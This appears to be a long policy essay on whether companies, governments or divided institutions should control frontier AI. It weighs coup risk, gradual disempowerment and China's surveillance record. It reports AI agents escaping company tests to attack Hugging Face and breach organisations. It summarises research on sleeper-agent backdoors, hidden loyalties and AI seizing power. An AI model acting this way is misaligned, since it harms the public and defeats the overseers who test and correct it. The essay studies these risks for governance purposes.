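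Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

These cases support regulation better than they support custody or a national project. The agents got out of the companies' own tests and were not stolen by foreign spies, and a government laboratory could make the same mistake unless it isolated its tests better. The cases do show that a developer may not know what its agents are doing and that outsiders may learn about it late. Mandatory testing and reporting would address both problems. The harm so far has been small. Amodei himself writes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging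 Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal, so the case for stronger measures rests on a forecast of what more capable agents would do.

Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents complicates the case for tight control. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had used a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A government that restricted every capable model would still have to give defenders access to some of them.

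### What the companies have asked governments to do

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter with 1,224 signatures.

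The letter had unusually senior support. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. But one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, including DeepMind.

In September, Amodei called for companies to start slowing down. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wanted those governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he thought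 companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By November 30 he was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for American legislation, which Common Dreams describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
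- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller experiments. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

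The companies also took their requests to the Security Council on September 23. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted each country to build its own expertise, which a national regulator would also need.

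Axios reports that American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to exploit. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

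### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

In October 2025 the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued that this usually happens, according to The New Indian Express.

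Some of Amodei's proposals could work this way. A team of evaluators would burden a start-up more than a large company, the objection Vice President Vance makes to heavy rules in general. A waiting period that applies to everyone tends to keep the leader in front. In most industries, competitors allowed to agree on limits could form a cartel. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's November essay. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

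One reply is that the people asking for rules are sincere. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Albergotti, a journalist with no stake in the letter, also thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Both are probably right, but a sincere person can still propose a rule that shuts out competitors.

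Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that the worry that rules will protect incumbents deserves serious consideration but doesn't justify having no rules. Legislators can reduce that risk by exempting small developers, as the EU does in effect with its compute threshold, and by paying evaluators from public funds. They can also impose measures that companies would not welcome, such as Khanna's criminal penalties, which would be hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic.

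Karpf's criticism of Amodei also supports the case for regulation. He doubts that the industry should police itself and thinks a race between "unencumbered" companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. If the companies' motives are suspect, that is a reason for someone else to write the rules.

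## The case against trusting governments with powerful AI

If companies shouldn't write their own rules for AI, governments could write them, but officials can have bad motives too. The main argument against trusting governments is that AI could remove a check on their power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, but they would not need them if AI did their work. A small group might exploit this deliberately, or the check might disappear without anyone planning it. Critics also argue that governments lack the skill to manage AI, and that a ruler who decides what counts as misuse can define it to include criticism of himself.

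### Why rulers need people who can refuse

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt described rulers' dependence on other people long before modern AI. In a passage from *On Violence*, reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because one man could then "destroy whomever he pleased" at the push of a button.

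A soldier can decline to fire, an official can stall an order or leak it to the press, and workers can strike, which costs the state tax revenue. A ruler has to guess how they will react before he gives an order. Much of this restraint is hard to see because it consists of orders that rulers never gave.

In August 1991, commanders of the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Refusal failed in China two years earlier, when General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. The authorities imprisoned him and sent the army in under other officers. Refusal seems to work when many people refuse together or when the ruler can't easily replace them. AI could therefore weaken this check on rulers well before it could do every soldier's job, by making the people who refuse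 easier to replace.

People's ability to refuse orders can also do harm. Soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also overthrow an elected government, and officials can obstruct policies that voters chose. An automated army that reliably obeyed the law might even make coups rarer. The danger comes from machines that obey a person instead of the law, so anyone making this argument has to explain how a ruler would get them.

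### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, offer such an explanation. They argue that a small group could use sufficiently capable AI to take over a country, even an established democracy, without the broad cooperation that earlier coups needed. They identify three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** The head of an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that follow his orders, including illegal ones.
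- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who builds or alters an AI system makes it appear to serve its users while it actually serves him. If an army adopts the system, or developers use it to build later ones, the hidden loyalty could spread.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack, design weapons or persuade.

All three apply to heads of companies as well as heads of government, though not equally. A head of government is best placed to install openly loyal AI in the army and the police, where it matters most, because he already commands them. A company head could do the same in his own firm but would still have to overcome the state's forces. Secret loyalty is easier for a company head, whose staff train the models. An official would need an accomplice at the developer, or a hacker. Either could have exclusive access,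 since companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a government could gain the same advantage by taking custody of the models.

Market concentration would help a secret loyalty spread. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. The paper's concern is that a failure in one service could affect many companies at once, but a hidden loyalty would spread the same way.

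Researchers have already shown a simple version of hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Loyalty to one person is much harder to build, because the system would have to recognise what served that person in situations nobody had planned for.

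Automating an army could be dangerous even under an honest government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that someone could take over AI-controlled forces through political subversion, a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack. A successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of an enemy's weapons, while bombing would only destroy them.

Anyone who attempted a coup without human helpers would have to trust the AI. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such an attempt would also make it very easy for AI systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotter couldn't easily use people to control them. OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a would-be dictator has reason to worry. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but if it didn't, everyone else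 would lose their freedom whether he or the AI ended up in charge.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could lose their influence over the state even if nobody tried to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because those citizens vote and partly because states need them to function. They think we tend to overlook the second reason because we have never seen a state that could function without its people.

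On taxes, they draw a comparison with the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and people who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics. If AI did most of a country's work, its government would similarly get much of its revenue from AI profits. It would have less to gain from educating people and less to lose by taking away their rights.

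A government currently has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, or doing too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Automated security forces would remove that constraint, and AI surveillance could help officials stop a protest before it began. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complex for most people to follow without its help. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the existing law was.

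This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, and each step towards it would look sensible at the time. AI administrators work day and night and, if the state controls them successfully, don't take bribes or build up power of their own. A country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues think the state could make the political problem worse if it responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Citizens would have money to live on, but the state would have leverage over them because it would be paying them rather than relying on their taxes.

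The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Political scientists disagree about how far oil revenue causes autocracy, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Politicians also court pensioners because they vote in large numbers, even though most no longer work or serve in the army. Votes therefore give people some influence of their own, at least while officials count them honestly and losing governments leave office. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the pensioners' children still work and serve in the army.

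The economic premise is also a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work, so displaced workers would have no more complex jobs to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for much of the work, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

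If the forecast is right, though, this route would be harder to reverse than a failed coup, because voters can remove a would-be dictator, but an election would not make the state depend on their work again.

### Do governments know enough to manage AI?

A well-meaning government could still manage AI badly. An expert comment for the University of Oxford (2026) on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models refers to the "limited capacity and/or interest of states" to regulate such systems. A government that lacks capacity can hire engineers, but that won't help much if its leaders don't want to regulate.

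Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace part of the problem to the analogies lawmakers use for AI. Lawmakers treat it as a product in one law, infrastructure in another and an online platform in a third, and the resulting rules can contradict each other. The researchers compare this to the regulation of Bitcoin, which American authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity under trading law. They also find that regulators focus on systems already in use, after developers have made design choices that are hard to undo.

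Their criticism applies to regulation as well as custody, but it doesn't show that governments can't learn. They concede that officials often use analogies successfully in new situations. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a state can build a team able to test frontier models. Running a frontier laboratory would take far more expertise, so doubts about government competence are the strongest when applied to a national project.

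A government can be too clumsy to manage AI well and still be at risk of a coup that uses it, because skill can be uneven within one state. An intelligence agency may be much better at using AI than the regulator is at supervising it. A government without its own experts would also depend on contractors, and would be less able to notice if one of them had built a secret loyalty into the government's systems.

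### Who decides what counts as misuse?

A government that restricts AI to prevent misuse has to define misuse, and its definition can include dissent. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on December 3, 2024, he was in a bitter dispute with an opposition-controlled parliament. He claimed that he needed martial law partly to root out "anti-state" elements, according to Chronicle.lu's *South Korea's Yoon Removed from Office over Martial Law, Election Looms* (2025). A president who controlled the most capable models could use the same label to deny them to his critics, or to justify using them for surveillance.

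Such a definition could protect a ruler from elections without abolishing them. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* explains, voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but a government can weaken that threat by restricting speech. If officials also have better AI than their opponents, their advantage grows. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a state trying to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could become the main judge of acceptable expression.

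Officials can abuse a ban on AI misuse more easily when the law defines misuse vaguely. A ban on helping someone make a dangerous pathogen leaves them little room to stretch it, but a ban on "extremism" or on content that "undermines national unity" leaves a lot. A ban on hacking falls in between, because researchers use similar methods to find and fix flaws. Criminal law has always had this problem, and democracies try to limit it with precise definitions and independent judges. The risk of abuse is therefore a stronger argument for narrow rules that people can challenge in court than for having no rules.

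International pressure is a weak safeguard. The German research institute GIGA (2025) concluded after the Paris summit that rivalry between states had reduced the guardrails against governments and companies using AI for autocratic purposes.

### Armies, courts and private owners

Parts of this case depend on capabilities that AI doesn't have yet. No army can replace most of its soldiers with machines, and no government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits. Hiding a secret loyalty from careful testing would also take more capable models. Other parts depend on institutions as they are now. Regulators lack expertise, some laws define misuse to include dissent, and a few companies and agencies get the best models before anyone else.

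Militaries usually adopt new systems slowly. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years", but more than half a century later armies still consist mostly of people. The F-35 fighter took about fourteen years to get from the main development contract to its first combat-ready squadron. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will be pressured to replace human operators, because refusing a superior system may look irresponsible. It says human control, which leaves people able to disobey, helped avoid nuclear war, and it questions whether military AI would leave room for such disobedience.

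Slow procurement is therefore a good reason to doubt that any army will soon run without people. It protects less against automated surveillance, which can run on ordinary computers, using data that states already hold. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as dramatically reducing the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. A coup may also need only enough machines that obey its leaders to hold the capital.

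Supporters of state control can also point out that courts and elections still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, so critics have to explain why the means of correcting it would fail.

South Korea is a good test. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, recounts that President Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament and tried to track judges and politicians. Parliamentary staff held off special forces with barricades and fire extinguishers while lawmakers voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it after six hours. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him the following April. Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the separation of powers with defeating him.

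The institutions worked partly because they had help from people who could refuse. The court attributed the quick vote in part to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Automated forces might not have hesitated, and AI surveillance would have made it easier to find the judges and politicians. The critics can therefore explain how institutions might fail to correct abuses of power in a state with automated forces, but their account doesn't yet apply to a democracy whose soldiers are human.

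AI systems might be able to refuse as well. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. If every developer trained its models this way, and the training remained effective, AI systems could restore some of the check that human refusal provided. But only the person who gave the order may know that a model refused, so its refusal may not spread to others as a soldier's can. That person could then have the model retrained or use a more obedient one.

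Relying on such refusals would also leave a private company to decide which uses of power are legitimate. A Lawfare essay asks where Anthropic gets the authority to write what it calls a constitution. Voters can't remove a company's head, so private holders of powerful AI are in this respect less accountable than an elected government, though not necessarily less so than a dictator.

But a company's head also answers to the state. The police can arrest him, a court can order his company to stop, and he has no army with which to resist. A head of government already commands the armed forces, and a national project would give the same person control of the most capable AI. The fear of a coup is therefore a stronger objection to a national project than to other forms of state control. Custody would carry a smaller risk of the same kind. The risk is lower under regulation, because companies would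 still run the models and the state would have to act through them to misuse one.

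## The case for dividing control among governments, companies and courts

A company has reasons to take too much risk with AI, and a government that holds the most capable models could use them to avoid answering to its voters. People who accept both points often conclude that no single institution should control the technology. Under divided control, companies would still build the models, but legislators, judges, auditors and company employees could each expose or stop an abuse.

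The idea of dividing control over AI comes from constitutions that split a state's powers between branches. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply it to AI by proposing a "federalized, polycentric" system in which citizens, the state, enterprises and AI systems limit one another. They confine the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it depends on institutions that can share power, so it offers little to people living under one-party rule.

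Dividing control over AI creates a check only if at least two bodies can catch the same abuse. Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, of Anglia Ruskin University, assign each question about AI to whoever can enforce an answer, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. Developers keep models under control, regulators decide who gets access, the institutions that use a model decide what to delegate to it, and governments handle the distribution of benefits and power. Each then has a clear duty, but if the regulator is corrupt, nobody else is watching over access.

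### One national project or several

The choice between one developer and several affects every other check. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought, compares the two options for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental work as well as a person. Forethought calls the comparison a rough note and considers its conclusions tentative.

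A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would probably protect it well. But some of the risk of theft grows with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be as exposed as several small ones. It would also be a more valuable target, and China might try harder and earlier to steal from it. Forethought therefore thinks merging is more likely to protect models from weaker thieves than from China. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, which weakens the case for merging to prevent espionage.

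Merging would reduce racing between Western developers, though teams inside one project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a bigger lead and more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. An American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

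It is clearer that merging AI projects into one would concentrate power. Fewer outside engineers would have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty in the project's models, and no competitor would push it to sell its best system instead of keeping it. The project would also be closer to the president. Its designers could try to limit its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby politicians. But it would follow these rules only while someone could enforce them, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

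That guess depends partly on another guess, that the government could regulate the race between several companies. Forethought called this "pretty feasible" in 2024, but two years later Congress had still not passed a law to do it. Having several projects also creates more chances for a developer to lose control of a model. Someone who expects weak regulation and fears an accident more than a coup could reasonably prefer one project.

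Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's Action Plan, has more practical objections. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he points out that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and that a government project might be unable to employ them. He doubts that taxpayers would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. He also opposes a single licensing body, because AI's risks are too varied for one office to handle and because both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it.

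### Congress, courts and auditors

Outsiders can check whether a developer meets its duties only if those duties produce evidence they can inspect. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal site Just Security, that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. An auditor could not verify compliance with a duty to "be careful", but could verify compliance with a duty to test a model before staff use it and keep the results, by asking for the results and comparing their dates with the company's records.

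Congress can make concealment harder by requiring companies to report incidents and by questioning executives and officials under oath in committee. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, would ask which models the companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether any safety test had results too embarrassing to publish. Congressional oversight fails when the majority does not want to embarrass a president of its own party, or when members can't judge the answers. Just Security reported in the spring of 2026 that bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in committee. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, considers Congress unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could teach legislators a lot, but it could not stop companies or officials from acting.

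Courts can stop an official who acts without legal authority. In the United States, they might also protect developers under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a system for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government suppression of speech in advance that American judges rarely allow. They regard limits on the release of open models as a prior restraint too, although they think the amendment probably doesn't protect the weights themselves. Such protection would be a serious obstacle to a president who wanted to silence an unfriendly developer, but also to a regulator with good reason to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Courts also do little about secret surveillance, because its targets don't know enough to sue.

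Outside auditors can find problems that a company would rather not report. Anthropic has circulated a draft law under which outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evaluators would have to register with the department, so they would not be wholly independent of the government, and any who relied on developers for fees would not be wholly independent of the companies either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new expert agency that would also promote competition and protect personal data. Either body could inspect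 a model before a company sells it, but would not necessarily learn what an intelligence service does with it afterwards.

### People, contracts and machines that can refuse

Employees may know things that no auditor thinks to ask about. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for laws that let staff at frontier companies report dangers to the appropriate government offices without fear of retaliation. Such a law helps when a company is reckless, but an employee who discovers a secret deal between the company and the government needs to be able to report it elsewhere, such as to Congress or a court. This check also weakens as AI systems take over research, because fewer employees are left to notice problems.

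A company can refuse some uses in advance by writing limits into its government contracts. These limits can prevent an abuse before anyone has to sue, but the government can switch to a more willing supplier, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic asked for limits. Having several developers means they can expose one another, but it also gives an official more chances to find one that will agree to anything. Congress could prevent this by putting the same limits into law for every supplier.

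Another proposal, made by O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the person giving the orders wants them to break it. Such agents would restore some of the restraint a government loses when AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

The proposal's own supporters acknowledge a gap in it. They write in LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the law will always have loopholes and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Suppose a president orders such a system to silence a newspaper. It might refuse to have the editor arrested without charge but use an obscure tax rule to close the paper legally. A ruler with a loyal majority could also change the law, and whoever controls the system's weights could retrain it. The article's title suggests another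 safeguard. "Advice and consent" is the constitutional term for the Senate's power to approve senior appointments, and senators could have a similar power over major government AI systems, before officials come to depend on them.

Someone still has to decide what a model should refuse when no law applies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving that choice to 100 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for two years. After three months of briefings, they would pick three model constitutions, the documents that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. Formally, this would take the decision away from both the company and the president. But CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would help compile the briefings and evaluate the candidate constitutions, which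 would give the administration a way to influence the citizens.

The last check is to let many people use good models, so that newspapers, opposition parties and courts are not helpless against a government that has them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to tighten control of AI whatever anyone prefers, and wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it. Wide access also gives criminals good models. It helps less if developers keep their best models for internal use, or if the government can afford to run a thousand copies for each one its critics can run.

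### Five checks with one shared weakness

A simple calculation shows why a long list of checks can be misleading. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real institution. Suppose that five checks could each stop a certain abuse, that each fails one time in five, and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all five fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

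or about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a single event that disables all five. In the other 95% of cases the checks work as before, so the chance of total failure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503,

or about 5%. The shared weakness has made failure more than 150 times as likely. Adding five more checks that the same event could disable would barely help, because the total could never fall below 5%. Two checks with no shared weakness would fail together only 4% of the time, so they would protect people slightly better than the original five. Independence matters more than number.

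The calculation overstates the protection from these checks because it assumes that each could stop the abuse alone. A whistleblower can raise an alarm but can't order anyone to stop, and a judge can give that order but has to hear about the problem first. If each works four times in five, together they stop the abuse only 64% of the time. A divided system therefore needs more than one source of information and more than one body that can act on it.

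In the United States, the most obvious shared weakness is the president's control over federal agencies. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a new regulator, probably with five members and ideally independent of the White House. He thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it independent, because the Supreme Court has rejected most limits on the president's power to dismiss agency heads. A president could promise to remove members only for good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. A new commission, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department might therefore amount to only one check on a president who wants to abuse AI.

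CAISI shows how easily such a check can fail. *What Should Be Done*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, recounts that senior officials dismissed the office's new head within days of hiring him. The office's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis over Mythos.

Secrecy can also weaken several checks at once, because a single decision to classify a programme can keep legislators, judges and reporters from learning about it. So could dependence on one AI supplier. If auditors, congressional staff and court clerks all used the same company's model to read documents, a hidden loyalty in that model could mislead them all.

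### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin. An AI bill would usually need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks the first is probably achievable and the second very hard without another shock like the attack on Hugging Face.

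He sees the best prospects for measures that already have support in both parties, starting with better protection of model weights against Chinese theft and tighter controls on chip exports. Whistleblower protection, compulsory reports of incidents to Congress, and "kill switches" might also attract large majorities, though he is less sure of those. Congress could add funding for CAISI to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Senators can block nominees, and committees can hold hearings without the president's signature.

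Wiblin wants Congress to slow AI development and considers these measures inadequate for that purpose. They also divide power unevenly, because most restrain companies or China and few restrain the executive. More money for CAISI would strengthen an office that the president's appointees can tell to stop work. Hearings and reports sent directly to Congress would do more to divide power, since they give legislators information that the administration does not control.

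The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* urges Congress to focus on curbing executive power, and welcomes the veto as protection against heavy regulation. But the president can also veto limits on his own power, and has more reason to veto those. Congress probably has a better chance of enacting such limits if it puts them in a must-pass bill and offers him something he wants in exchange.

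Anthropic's draft law would limit both AI companies and the government. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The Cato Institute likes the clear threshold and also wants a judge to decide. An AI company benefits from a law that makes its models hard to block, though the same rule would protect a rival that the president disliked. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which would remove a set of regulators who do not answer to the president.

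### Speed in an emergency

Critics object that divided control may be too slow when a dangerous model is already loose. With the figures from the example, if five bodies all had to approve an order to block a dangerous model, and each wrongly refused one time in five, the order would go through only about a third of the time. The Cato Institute concedes that strong protection for free speech would slow the government's response to an incident.

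Supporters can reply that a divided system doesn't need five vetoes. One official could issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses within days unless a judge extends it. Auditors and legislators would review the order afterwards. Temporary restraining orders in American courts already work in a similar way. A judge can grant one before hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a review agency with emergency powers set out in law and safeguards against capture by the industry.

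Rasser argues that without such an institution, government action can depend on companies' unchecked claims, and he cites the June order on Mythos as an example. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. The Commerce Department sent its order about 24 hours later. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim, and Anthropic says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government was able to act quickly, and a rule requiring the department to defend the order before a judge within a few days of issuing it would not have delayed it.

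However, temporary powers often persist. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later, because each later president renewed it. Limiting the number of renewals would help, as would requiring Congress to vote on the second renewal.

Divided control would not prevent all misuse. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no court can recall the copies, so divided control has to include testing before release. The developer of a closed model can switch it off without waiting for an order, so it can act faster than any official. That only helps if the developer notices the problem, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

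## What governments' record with AI shows

People who want governments to control powerful AI, people who distrust governments with it, and people who want to divide control all predict how officials will behave. Governments have used automated systems for more than a decade, so their record offers a partial test of these predictions. Most of that record concerns facial recognition, welfare software and weapons, which are far less capable than frontier AI, so it is a better guide to officials' motives than to what they could do with today's models.

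### Have states used AI to tighten political control?

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local police to buy facial-recognition software and whether the software then reduces unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government purchasing contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other public-security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population.

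Police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. The researchers therefore used local weather to predict which places would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Thunderstorms can keep people at home but are unlikely to affect police budgets directly. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

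Testing whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with different amounts of software. Leaving out their control variables, the main result is approximately

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × software,

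with everything measured in standard deviations from the average. Where the police have an average amount of software, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises it by 0.92. Where they have one standard deviation more software, the same weather raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Software bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of a richer or better-run local government.

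Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits did desk work. This is a small, early version of the automated security forces that critics of state control fear. Within two years of a first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm selling the software had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and was about three times as likely to start exporting.

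In a later working paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These countries' political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the imports, though the imports may have been a symptom of that decline rather than a cause.

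The estimate that software reduces the effect by a quarter is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model it is only weakly statistically significant, though it meets the usual threshold once the researchers account for population. They also had to count unrest from news reports about China, which censors its news. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. In November 2022 protests against Covid restrictions spread through several Chinese cities despite widespread surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

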